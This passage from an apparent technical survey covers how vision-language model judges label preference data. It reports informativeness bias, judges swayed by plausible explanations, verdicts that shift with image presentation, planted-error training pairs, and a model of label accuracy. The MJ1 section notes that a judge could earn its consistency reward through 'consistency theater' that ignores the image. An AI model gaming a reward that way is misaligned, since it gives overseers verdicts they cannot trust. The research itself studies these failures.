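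The rubric's writer also decides which errors matter. In another example from the paper, the question is which dating app is most popular in Mexico. The chart shows Tinder at 48%, but a Spanish flag in its toolbar suggests that the data may be for Spain. Naming Tinder is the essential criterion, while noticing the flag has a weight of 1, the same as listing the other apps. An answer that attributes the figures to Mexico gets 3.5 points, and one that points out the possible mismatch gets 4. Both meet the essential criterion, so neither could be the rejected answer in a pair, and the policy learns nothing from the difference.

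Developers with no stronger model to write their rubrics can use human reference answers or questions with known solutions. Without either, the model in training may misread the image and write a rubric that treats its misreading as the correct answer.

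## Judges that decide without relying on the image

A judge given a correct rubric can compare an answer with its text and hardly needs the image. Without a rubric, the judge has to check the answer against the image. Three studies from 2026 show that verdicts often depend on other things instead, such as how much an answer says or whether it includes a reason. Sometimes the same model reads the image correctly when asked about it directly.

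### A preference for the answer that says more

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that compared two answers to a question about a park's name, given a photograph of a park bench. One answer correctly said that the name wasn't visible. The other made up a name and claimed it was inscribed on the bench. The judge picked the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image doesn't show a name. The researchers call this informativeness bias, a preference for the answer that adds more facts, explanation or context, even if the image contradicts it.

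Measuring the bias required first determining which answer in each pair was more informative. GPT-4o was given the question and both answers without the image, and told to compare helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail while ignoring correctness. People made the same comparison for 100 pairs from each of two judge benchmarks, and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of the pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94% of those from VL-RewardBench.

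The bias is the judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative one:

$$\text{IB}=\text{Acc}_{\text{more}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{less}}$$

A judge scores zero if it is equally accurate on both kinds of pair, and 100 points if it always picks the more informative answer. The table gives results on MLLM-as-a-Judge after the researchers corrected labels they considered wrong.

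| Judge | Accuracy, all pairs | More informative answer is better | Less informative answer is better | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4% | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

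When people preferred the less informative answer, all five judges chose it less than half the time. Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. Always choosing the more informative answer would therefore score 68%, slightly more than any of the eight judges in the study. When each kind of answer was preferred in half the pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

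Informative answers tend to be longer, so the researchers also controlled for length. They had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair without adding information, then kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. So balancing the length of preferred and rejected answers, as RLAIF-V does, would not remove this bias from labels based on whole answers.

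### Judging without the image

Removing the image made little difference to the judges' accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by one point on MLLM-as-a-Judge and by 3.2 points on VL-RewardBench. Among six judges, the largest loss on either benchmark was 4.0 points, and LLaVA-1.6 34B scored one point higher on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

Zou and colleagues' conclusion that judges are "nearly blind" to images is too strong, because a text-only rule scores 68% on the benchmark, which leaves little room for the image to help. The judges did use the image, but not enough to overcome their preference for detail. The image helped more when the less informative answer was better, and removing it increased the bias by up to 18.6 points.

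### Correcting the answers before comparing them

The researchers' remedy, BIRCH, needs no training. The judge first removes or qualifies any claims in the two answers that the image doesn't support. In one example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model can't be confirmed. The judge merges the corrected answers into one reference text, then compares the original answers with it.

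BIRCH improved all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. When the less informative answer was better, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. Judges with weaker vision, such as LLaVA-1.5 13B, gained less, probably because they corrected fewer of the errors. BIRCH about doubled the time per comparison in a test with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B.

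A simpler procedure, in which the judge answers the question itself and uses that answer as the reference, didn't work as well. GPT-4o became better at rejecting false but detailed answers. However, it also rejected true details that its own answer had left out, and its overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. BIRCH avoids this problem because its reference text covers the details in both answers.

Correction can also fail. In one case, the judge left the figure 5.2 million in the reference text when the correct value was 5,200 million. In another, the reference text was accurate, but the judge still chose the more informative answer.

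### Plausible explanations

Informative answers differ from plain ones in many ways. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, isolated one difference by changing only the explanation attached to an answer while keeping the image, question and answer fixed. Their benchmark, JUPE, has 180 main questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered 96 of these questions incorrectly and 84 correctly.

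Each answer appeared either by itself or with a plain justification, the reasoning that had produced it, or an argument written to persuade. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, from citing evidence to making threats. As controls, the researchers also attached empty phrases or reasoning from a different question. Without a reference answer, fourteen judges from five model families rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

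The table shows how a plain justification affected ten of the judges. The second column shows how often each judge was right when it answered the questions itself.

| Judge | Own accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, alone → explained | Correct answers rejected, alone → explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9% | 59.4% → 67.0% | 6.1% → 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.6% | 58.9% → 64.6% | 13.3% → 9.6% |
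| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 38.5% → 32.3% | 9.5% → 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.9% | 64.6% → 72.9% | 9.5% → 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 82.3% → 86.5% | 7.1% → 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47.2% | 71.9% → 61.5% | 22.6% → 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.0% | 56.2% → 74.0% | 27.4% → 9.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 49.4% | 33.3% → 72.9% | 60.7% → 23.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.6% | 59.4% → 69.8% | 33.3% → 17.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42.8% | 58.3% → 89.6% | 19.0% → 4.8% |
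| Mean of all 14 | 52.1% | 57.6% → 70.3% | 23.3% → 12.6% |

Even without explanations, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. GPT-5.4 mini accepted the most, probably because it had written them and repeated its mistakes when judging.

On average, persuasive arguments had no more effect than plain justifications. Across the 41 techniques, the persuasiveness of the language did not correlate with the increase in wrong answers the judges accepted. Empty phrases made the judges slightly stricter, so an explanation has to support the particular answer to make them more lenient. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer in 36% to 39% of cases, compared with 10% for empty phrases.

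### A lower bar for every answer

Explanations made judges accept more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell the two apart, $d'$, from how strict it is, $c$. If $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and $R_c$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

$$d'=z(R_w)-z(R_c),\qquad c=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w)+z(R_c)\right]$$

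The function $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A lower $c$ means the judge accepts answers more readily. For Qwen3-VL-32B, a plain justification lowered $c$ from −0.38 to −0.98, while $d'$ rose from 0.44 to 0.67. On average across all 14 judges, $c$ fell by 0.39 and $d'$ didn't clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer looking only at accuracy would miss most of the effect.

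If both answers in a preference pair include explanations, the judge's leniency toward each may largely cancel out. The risk is greater when a false answer includes reasons and the correct one is a short statement or expresses uncertainty. JUPE rates answers one at a time, so it doesn't test this directly. The effect of explanations was larger when the answer and explanation formed a single text, as they do in most VLM answers.

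### Do stronger judges resist better?

On average, explanations swayed commercial judges less than open ones. The eight open judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points when they saw explanations. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial judges and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the Qwen3-VL family, the drop was smaller for larger models, from 40 points for the 2B model to 18 for the 32B model. In the Gemma 3 family, the drop did not shrink steadily with size.

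Visual ability is a poor predictor of resistance to wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro but accepted twice as many wrong answers when they came with a plain justification. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted on the main questions but not on a second dataset about objects in photographs. All the commercial judges ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so they may do better with more reasoning.

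Changing the prompt helped some judges. In a test that used persuasive explanations, telling ten judges to be conservative increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and telling them to work out their own answer first increased it by 13%. The conservative prompt raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

### The same facts in a different presentation

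A verdict can also change when the answer stays the same but the evidence looks different. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, define the property that a reliable judge should have as state-conditional invariance:

$$\hat{y}\perp\phi\mid s$$

Here $s$ is what actually happened, $\phi$ is how the judge sees it, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Once $s$ is fixed, $\hat{y}$ should not depend on $\phi$. The verdict must also change when the outcome changes, because a judge that always outputs "fail" would meet the first requirement.

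The GridWM-Judge benchmark uses a simulator in which an agent moves through a small grid, picks up keys and opens doors. The judge sees pictures from a run and decides whether the agent completed its task. The simulator supplies the true outcome. Each successful run is paired with a failed one in which the agent takes the same actions in an altered world, for example one with the goal removed.

One test compared a single image containing all the frames with separate images of the same frames, using 18 pairs of runs. GPT-4o accepted 28% of the successful runs in the combined format and 78% in the separate one. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 0% to 61%, while Qwen3-8B went from 67% to 0%. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts in both formats, but only because it rejected almost every run. The prompts and run conditions also differed between formats, so layout may not be the only cause.

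Other tests changed one feature at a time, with 1,080 matched comparisons for each change. Adding visual noise changed whether the verdict was correct in 12.4% of comparisons, altering the visual style in 9.4%, and reversing the order of the frames in 21.1%. Many of these changes cancelled out. Reversing the frames, for example, made 136 correct verdicts wrong and 92 wrong verdicts correct. When each model and condition was analysed separately, none of the 180 tests was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The study therefore shows that verdicts are unstable, but not that a particular change reliably misleads a particular judge. It also covers grid worlds, which look very different from the photographs in most preference data.

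### The gap between seeing and judging

Zou and colleagues argue that models are worse at judging answers than at understanding images. They support this with examples like the park bench, but don't count how often a judge contradicts its own answer. The low accuracy on less informative answers isn't enough to show that they are right, because a judge that can't see an error would still be likely to choose the more detailed answer, since detail is one of the prompt's criteria.

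JUPE provides a better measurement. For 70 further questions that are easy for current models, GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers. The 14 judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly but still accepted 16.3% of the wrong answers, and 23.1% when a persuasive explanation was included. Even if judges accepted the wrong answer to every question they got wrong themselves, that would account for only 6.8 points. So in at least 9.5% of cases without an explanation, and 16.3% with one, the judges accepted an answer that conflicted with their own correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly and still accepted about 14% of the wrong answers, or 20% with a persuasive explanation.

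Park and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B also suggests that judges do not always rely on the image, since the model could see the relevant detail in just over half of the cases it misjudged. BIRCH supports this too, because it improves a judge's verdicts without changing the model.

Perception still matters, though. Zhang and colleagues gave two judges a written list of facts about each run instead of pictures. GPT-5.4 judged both runs in a pair correctly 76.5% of the time, up from 46.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 60.2% to 92.9%. The text also made it easier to work out what the agent was supposed to do, so removing the need to see doesn't explain all of the gain. GPT-5.4's gain was uncertain when the analysis allowed for differences between environments.

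These results support a weaker version of the claim, that part of the limit lies in how judges use their visual ability and that a different procedure can recover some of what they miss. On harder images, the judge may not have the right answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on less informative answers rose by only 5.5 points when it had its own answer as a reference, so either that answer was often wrong or the judge still didn't follow it.

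### Which errors claim checks would remove

None of the three studies tested claim-by-claim checks, but their likely effect can be inferred from how they work. Suppose the policy is given the photograph of the parked motorcycle, which has no legible brand name or badge, and is asked "What make is it?" The correct answer is "The photo doesn't show the make." The table shows how a false answer could become the preferred one in the pair.

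| Failure | How the false answer wins | Would claim checks remove the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness bias | "It's a Honda, a Japanese make known for reliable engines" says more. | Yes, if the score counts only errors |
| Misleading explanation | "It's a Honda, because the badge on the tank has a wing" sounds justified. | Only the influence of the explanation |
| Sensitivity to presentation | The judge rejects "It's a Honda" when it sees the photo alone but accepts it when the photo is part of a collage. | No |

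In all three cases, DPO would train the policy to name a make it cannot see.

Claim checks address informativeness bias because the judge answers a question such as "Is the motorcycle a Honda?" without comparing two answers. RLAIF-V's count gives no credit for the true statement that Honda is Japanese. FeedQuill's detail reward gives credit for extra claims, so it could restore some of the advantage of more informative answers.

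With an explanation, the judge would check the make and the badge separately, and the false answer could even lose a second point for the invented badge. But at best, this returns the judge to the condition in JUPE without explanations, where judges still accepted 57.6% of wrong answers and rejected more correct answers than they did with explanations. The correct answer here is at particular risk because it contains a negative claim, which can get garbled when it is rephrased as a yes-or-no question.

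Splitting the answer into separate checks doesn't address the effect of how the image is presented, because every check uses the same version of the image. Running each check once with the photo alone and once with the photo in the collage would show where the verdicts disagree, but would double the number of checks.

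## Pairs with a known order, and judges trained on them

A preference pair needs no judge if someone creates the worse answer by deliberately adding an error to a correct one. Informativeness bias and misleading explanations then cannot affect the label. The label is wrong only if the original answer was already false or the edited one happens to be true.

Researchers train policies directly on pairs with a known order. They also use these pairs to train judges, because it is easy to check a judge's verdict against the known order.

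### HA-DPO and POVID

HA-DPO (2023) and POVID (2024) are early examples of this approach, and both used a large commercial model to produce their pairs. For POVID, GPT-4V was given a good answer from existing training data and wrote a worse one, so the original always counted as the better answer.

A model that rewrites an answer tends to change its wording and length as well as its facts. *VaPR* reports that turning one answer into the other takes an average of 30 word edits for a POVID pair and 49 for an HA-DPO pair. In 76% of POVID's pairs, the worse answer is longer. A policy can learn to tell such answers apart without using the image.

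This seems to have happened with POVID. The policy trained on it with DPO soon had a positive margin $m$ on every training pair, meaning it ordered them all correctly. *VaPR* interprets this as overfitting to length and style. The FeedQuill experiments provide further evidence, since a reward model trained on POVID's pairs failed on human corrections.

The opposite problem arises when the two answers are too similar. SIMA, another method in the comparison, has a model criticize two of its own answers and choose the better one. About 20% of its pairs contained the same answer twice, and the policy trained on these pairs ordered only about half of them correctly.

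### VaPR's controlled edits

The 30,000 pairs in *VaPR* come from the data used for the supervised training of LLaVA 1.5. The researchers removed unsuitable items, such as multiple-choice questions, and sorted the rest into ten categories, including color, counting, spatial relations and captions. GPT-4o then edited the correct answers, using a separate prompt for each category because general prompts had often produced irrelevant changes or extra words.

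In one example, the editor changes "There are four planes visible in the image" to "There are six planes visible in the image". In another, it moves a man from beside a baby elephant in the water to far away from it, near the water's edge. The editor, GPT-4o, works from the question, the correct answer and a description of the task, so it does not have to interpret the image. For categories such as color and counting, the prompt also lists replacements it has used often and must avoid. Otherwise, the policy might learn that a particular color or number is usually wrong.

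The two answers in a pair differ by an average of six word edits and three tokens in length. People checked 500 pairs and found that 97% met the criteria for a good edit. If the same rate holds for the whole dataset, about 900 pairs do not meet them.

The researchers trained six policies from three model families with DPO and tested them on ten benchmarks.

| Policies | Average relative gain | Average gain in points |
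|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B and 13B | 6.5% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B and 7B | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B and 7B | 1.5% | 0.6 |

The percentages look larger than the gains in points because they give more weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, a rise from 16.8 to 20.6 on ConTextual is a gain of 23%, while a rise from 66.2 to 66.7 on SEED-Bench is a gain of less than 1%.

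VaPR still did better than the earlier datasets. LLaVA 1.5 7B averages 43.8 over the ten benchmarks. The public HA-DPO model averages 43.7, the POVID model 44.8 and the VaPR model 46.0. The datasets also differ in size and content, so cleaner edits may not explain the whole gap.

The gains depend on the contrast between the two answers. Scores fell when the researchers trained the same models to imitate only the correct answers. The average for Qwen2.5-VL 7B dropped from 67.3 to 59.0, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 67.9.

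VaPR also changed how the policies answer yes-or-no questions. On NaturalBench, the original models answered "yes" too often, while the trained models answered "no" more often than "yes". The researchers attribute this shift to better perception, but it could partly be a new bias towards "no". The shift did little harm on POPE, where LLaVA 1.5 7B's score fell by 0.5 points, compared with seven points for RLAIF-V.

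To test whether the method needs a commercial editor, the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They edited the same 10,000 answers with each model and trained three small policies on the results. The policies trained on Qwen's edits reached 99% of the performance of those trained on GPT-4o's.

That percentage is a share of the total score, not of the gain from training. Without preference training, Qwen2.5-VL 3B reaches 99% of the score it gets after training on all 30,000 of GPT-4o's pairs. The researchers also report that both sets of policies consistently beat the original models, which is stronger support for the open editor.

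### Errors that the policy would not make

A planted error teaches the policy little if the policy would never have made it. If a policy invents riders on parked motorcycles, a pair whose planted error is the motorcycle's color does not teach it to stop inventing riders. Sampling both answers from the policy, as RLAIF-V does, avoids this problem, but a judge must then find the mistakes.

The preferred answers in VaPR come from the policy's earlier training data, so they aren't the policy's own outputs either. The policy has probably seen many of them, and any errors in that data are treated as correct. The benchmarks in *VaPR* also barely measure the errors a policy makes in long descriptions, where POVID's model did poorly despite its high accuracy on AMBER.

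*VaPR* suggests combining the two approaches as future work. The policy would write the answers, a method such as RLAIF-V would select reliable ones, and an editor would plant errors in them. The preferred answers would then match the policy's style, though the errors would still come from the editor.

### Using the pairs to train a judge

A judge has to assess answers from many models, so the planted errors do not have to match one policy's mistakes, but they still have to resemble the errors the judge will see. Judges can also learn from critiques written by a model. LLaVA-Critic, a 7B judge published in 2025, learned from 113,000 examples that included AI-written critiques. It can score single answers or compare two.

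In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), Lin, Hu and colleagues tried to train a judge without human preferences or a stronger model. The team, mostly at Meta, used Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to write the answers, plant the errors and judge the pairs. The 100,000 prompts came from LLaVA-OneVision's training data.

For open-ended questions, the model writes two answers and then alters details in one, and the unaltered answer counts as better. In one example, the model changes a bustling downtown with glass skyscrapers to a quiet suburb with brick colonial buildings.

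Altering a detail works poorly for questions with short answers, because changing "A" to "D" gives the judge nothing to examine. For these questions, the model answers each one 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common answer counts as better and a randomly chosen different answer counts as worse.

Both methods assume that the preferred answer in each pair is correct. For example, the model might describe a woman riding a motorcycle that is actually parked, then change the motorcycle from red to blue in the altered version. The judge would have to prefer the first answer even though it invents a rider. A majority vote can also favor a wrong answer when the model usually misreads the image.

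### Filtering the judge's reasoning

The current judge compares the answers in each pair several times and writes out its reasoning. Lin and colleagues keep the reasoning only if it leads to the expected answer, and only for pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. They then fine-tune the judge on the reasoning they kept and start the next round with the improved judge.

The share of data that passed this filter rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the reasoning from later rounds was better in 55% of cases and the earlier reasoning in 10%.

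The table shows the judge's accuracy in percent, with GPT-4o for comparison. The averages give each category equal weight.

| Benchmark and category | Before training | After four rounds | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, average | 38.3 | 53.8 | 62.4 |
| General questions | 29.7 | 50.3 | 49.1 |
| Hallucination | 30.4 | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| Reasoning | 54.9 | 59.6 | 70.5 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, average | 49.9 | 53.9 | 71.3 |
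| General questions | 59.0 | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge | 50.6 | 55.6 | 72.0 |
| Reasoning | 51.7 | 53.1 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 31.7 | 32.9 | 66.8 |
| Visual questions | 56.5 | 68.9 | 87.2 |

The abstract gives the final VL-RewardBench score as 51%, but the paper's results give 53.8%. By either figure, the judge improved greatly but still scored only slightly above chance. It roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.6%) and the 90B version of Llama 3.2 Vision (53.9%), and beat GPT-4o only on general questions.

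Accuracy on hallucination also fluctuated between rounds, falling from 52.9% in the second to 42.6% in the third, then recovering to 51.4% in the fourth. More rounds therefore do not reliably produce a better judge, and a developer would need trusted labels to know when to stop training.

On Multimodal RewardBench, the judge hardly improved on general questions, reasoning or safety. The general questions come from two datasets, and the judge's accuracy on correctness rose from 54% to 64% on VisIT-Bench but fell from 58% to 52% on NoCaps. Lin and colleagues suspect that it fell because the NoCaps images are more varied than the training images. Safety probably hardly improved because the model never wrote harmful answers for the judge to reject.

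Judges trained on majority answers unexpectedly did better than judges trained on the correct answers supplied by the datasets, by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench reasoning and 9.5% on visual questions. One reason is that more of the majority-vote pairs passed the filter, but some of the advantage remained when the researchers used equal amounts of data. They suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for a bad reason. In one case, it preferred an answer for its style and overlooked an error in copied text. Filtering by verdict keeps such reasoning, and fine-tuning then reinforces it.

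### MJ1: a verdict that must follow the answer

A swap test also has a known result, because the judge's preference should stay the same even if nobody knows which answer is better. *MJ1* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Haize Labs, uses this check as a training reward. The judge starts from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and writes its verdict in five stages:

1. It describes what the images show.
2. It extracts claims from each answer.
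3. It checks every claim against its description.
4. It compares the answers on criteria for the task.
5. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The description comes first because VLMs tend to attend less to the image as they generate more text. If the judge looked for evidence only at the end, its verdict might depend mostly on the wording of the answers.

After some supervised training on examples of this format, the researchers used GRPO with the reward

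$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{correct}}+R_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term rewards a properly structured output and is worth at most 0.2. $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the answer marked as better, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1 if its preference stays the same after the swap.

To test consistency, a program swaps the two answers and relabels the judge's observations, claims and checks to match. It deletes the comparison and the scores, and the judge writes both again. Before the researchers added the consistency reward, the judge picked the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the labels were balanced. Afterwards, it picked each about equally often.

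A judge that prefers the worse answer in both orders still gets the full consistency reward. The judge also reuses its original description of the image after the swap, so any visual error in it remains. The paper acknowledges that a judge could earn the reward with "consistency theater", text that is coherent but does not depend on the image.

An experiment on the untrained model suggests that the image affects its verdicts. They were most consistent when the model was given the right image, less so with a blank one, and least with an image from another question. With a wrong image, the model's observations contradicted claims written about the right one.

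### MJ1's results

The chain of stages helped a little even without training. On 500 pairs from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), the prompt raised the base model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% for image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% for reasoning. The reasoning gain amounts to eight or nine pairs and could be due to chance.

After training, *MJ1* reached 77.0% on the whole benchmark, compared with 58.5% for its base model. Gemini 3 Pro had the next-best result.

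| MMRB2 task | Base model | MJ1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images from text | 60.0 | 80.2 | 74.4 |
| Editing images | 59.5 | 78.1 | 74.9 |
| Text mixed with images | 57.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Reasoning about images | 57.3 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| Average | 58.5 | 77.0 | 76.3 |

The overall lead of 0.7 points is small, and Gemini 3 Pro was better on two of the four tasks, including reasoning, the task most similar to judging a VLM's answers about an image. Still, the 19-point gain over the base model on reasoning is substantial.

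The researchers did not train a version without the chain or the swap reward, so it is unclear how much of that gain comes from either. Ordinary training on the same data might have achieved much of it. They chose 70,000 training pairs to match the benchmark's subjects, including 20,000 from RLAIF-V for reasoning. Another AI judge labeled those pairs, so MJ1 may have learned some of that judge's mistakes.

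### Ranking three versions of an answer

Park and colleagues had found that judges accept false text about details they can see, and to correct this they trained a judge on planted visual errors. They began with answers that matched the known solution. A model listed three to six visual details that each answer depended on, such as a count or a color, and then wrote two worse versions of the answer. One made the visual details false but kept the original reasoning, and the other also made the reasoning faulty.

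The judge must rank the correct answer first, the version with only visual errors second, and the version with both visual and reasoning errors last. It gets a reward of 1 for the correct order, 2/3 if two neighboring answers are swapped, 1/3 if the order is further off, and 0 if it is completely reversed. The version with only visual errors is the important one because its reasoning is plausible, whereas judges already reject answers with both kinds of error fairly reliably.

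Training Flex-Judge, an existing 7B judge, on 3,000 of these sets reduced its errors on answers with false visual details.

| Kind of error | Flex-Judge | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge also misreads the detail when asked directly | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| The judge reads the detail correctly but accepts the false text | 14.1% | 7.6% |
| All errors | 23.5% | 14.3% |

The second kind of error fell by almost half and the first by less than a third. This fits the idea that it is easier to train a judge to use what it sees than to improve its vision. But the researchers made the test answers in much the same way as the training data, so the judge may partly have learned to recognize planted errors.

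Gains were smaller on ordinary answers that people had compared. The judge's accuracy on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, excluding ties, rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. The accuracy of a 4B judge based on Qwen3-VL rose from 66.3% to 69.1%, about the same as LLaVA-Critic's 68.9%. LLaVA-Critic was trained on much more data, and Park and colleagues warn that some of it may overlap with the benchmark.

Another experiment, with 10,000 training examples, separated the effects of the data and the reward. Ordinary preference pairs raised Flex-Judge's accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1%. Pairs with planted errors raised it to 64.4%, and rewarding the judge for the order of all three answers raised it to 64.8%. Most of the improvement on natural answers therefore came from training on preferences of any kind, and only 0.3 points came from the planted errors.

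The paper's claim that its judges match GPT-4o at scoring single answers is doubtful. The paper reports an average correlation with human scores of 0.466 for the 7B judge and 0.439 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure is a plain average, but the plain average of the 7B judge's 14 task results is 0.350, so the two reported figures do not seem comparable.

### VIABLE: when fine-tuning does not help

Good training pairs may not be enough for a harder judging task. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers meant for blind and low-vision people, who often cannot check an answer for themselves. The questions concern videos of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands handling objects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 altered correct answers to include one or two of 12 kinds of failure, ranging from missing evidence to unsafe advice. In a check of 200 examples, 94.8% contained the intended failure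 and 6.8% also contained an unintended one.

Even these planted failures were difficult for judges. When comparing a correct answer with its damaged version, GPT-5.4 picked the correct one in both orders for 65.4% of pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B did so for 27.5%, and it picked whichever answer came second for about half of the pairs.

GPT-5.4 also preferred its own answers to the reference answers in 94.2% of pairs. The benchmark counts this as bias, although some of GPT-5.4's answers may have been better.

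In the main test, the judge must name the kind of failure and may give two guesses. GPT-5.4 was right 52.6% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 examples, first by imitation and then with DPO. They also tried adding checks when the judge is used, which requires no training.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Outdoor walks | Indoor scenes | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
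| No extra training | 24.9% | 23.7% | 25.9% |
| Fine-tuned by imitation | 24.9% | 23.9% | 26.6% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 24.6% | 23.5% | 26.4% |
| Checks added at the time of judging | 28.1% | 30.0% | 30.5% |

Two random guesses among 12 kinds of failure would be right 16.7% of the time, so the judge was only modestly above chance both before and after training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a shortage of labels is not the only obstacle. Their experiment covers one model and two standard training methods, so it does not rule out success with methods like those of Park and colleagues. Naming a failure in a video is also harder than choosing the better of two answers about a photograph.

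The added checks run in stages. The judge first looks for wording problems, such as redundancy. Other programs then detect objects, estimate their distance and track them through the video. Using this evidence, the judge checks separately for errors in perception, reasoning and advice, and reports the two failures it is most confident about.

These checks also helped GPT-5.4, by 2.4 to 6.0 points, so they are useful even to a strong judge. In a smaller test with Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 29.8% with the full procedure, 25.9% without the visual programs and 21.1% without the separate stages, so extra visual evidence alone was not enough. The procedure takes 64 to 124 seconds per answer, compared with 13.5 seconds for the judge alone, so labeling thousands of training pairs with it would be slow.

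Better diagnoses also led to answers that people preferred. Zhao and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from the judge, with and without the added checks. Two blind or low-vision people compared 20 pairs of revised answers each. They preferred the version based on the added checks in 67.5% of comparisons and the other version in 17.5%. The participants rated how clear, useful and safe the answers seemed, but were not asked to check them against the videos.

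## How judge errors become wrong labels

Training and extra checks reduce a judge's mistakes but do not remove them. A mistake about a single claim does not always produce a wrong label, because the label depends only on which answer has more rejected claims. How often the judge prefers the wrong answer depends on how often it rejects false claims and how often it rejects true ones.

### From claims to pairs

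Let $a$ be the probability that the judge rejects a false claim and $b$ the probability that it rejects a true one. If an answer makes $n$ claims and $f$ of them are false, the expected number of rejections is

$$\mathbb{E}[n_{\text{rej}}]=af+b(n-f)=bn+(a-b)f$$

For two answers A and B of equal length, the term $bn$ drops out of the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}[n_{\text{rej}}(B)]-\mathbb{E}[n_{\text{rej}}(A)]=(a-b)(f_B-f_A)$$

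Label accuracy therefore depends on the gap between $a$ and $b$. A judge that becomes stricter about everything raises both rates and may not separate the answers any better. If $a=b$, the two counts have the same distribution, so the label is equally likely to favor either answer. If $a<b$, the label usually favors the worse answer.

The rates in this example are invented. Answers A and B each make eight claims. One of A's claims is false, and three of B's are. The judge's errors on different claims are independent, and the program discards ties.

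| Judge | a | b | Expected difference in rejections | A preferred (correct) | Tie | B preferred (wrong) | Correct labels among kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 76.7% | 16.0% | 7.3% | 91.3% |
| Weaker judge | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 57.5% | 20.7% | 21.8% | 72.5% |
| Majority of three weaker judges, independent errors | 0.648 | 0.104 | 1.1 | 66.9% | 20.2% | 12.8% | 83.9% |

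The weaker judge rejects false claims three times as often as true ones, yet more than a quarter of its labels are wrong. Keeping only pairs whose counts differ by at least two raises the share of correct labels to 80%, but it reduces the share of pairs kept from 79% to 43%.

Overlap between the answers helps more, because verdicts on shared claims cancel out. If the two answers share five true claims, the share of correct labels rises from 72.5% to 83% with no change to the judge. Sampling both answers from one policy, as RLAIF-V does, can therefore improve the labels when the answers have claims in common.

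When answers differ in length, $b$ matters again. With the weaker judge, four additional true claims add 0.8 expected rejections to an answer, the same increase as turning two true claims into false ones. A judge that often rejects true claims therefore favors short answers even when they are no more accurate.

Unlike RLAIF-V's human agreement rates, these percentages leave out ties.

### When a vote helps

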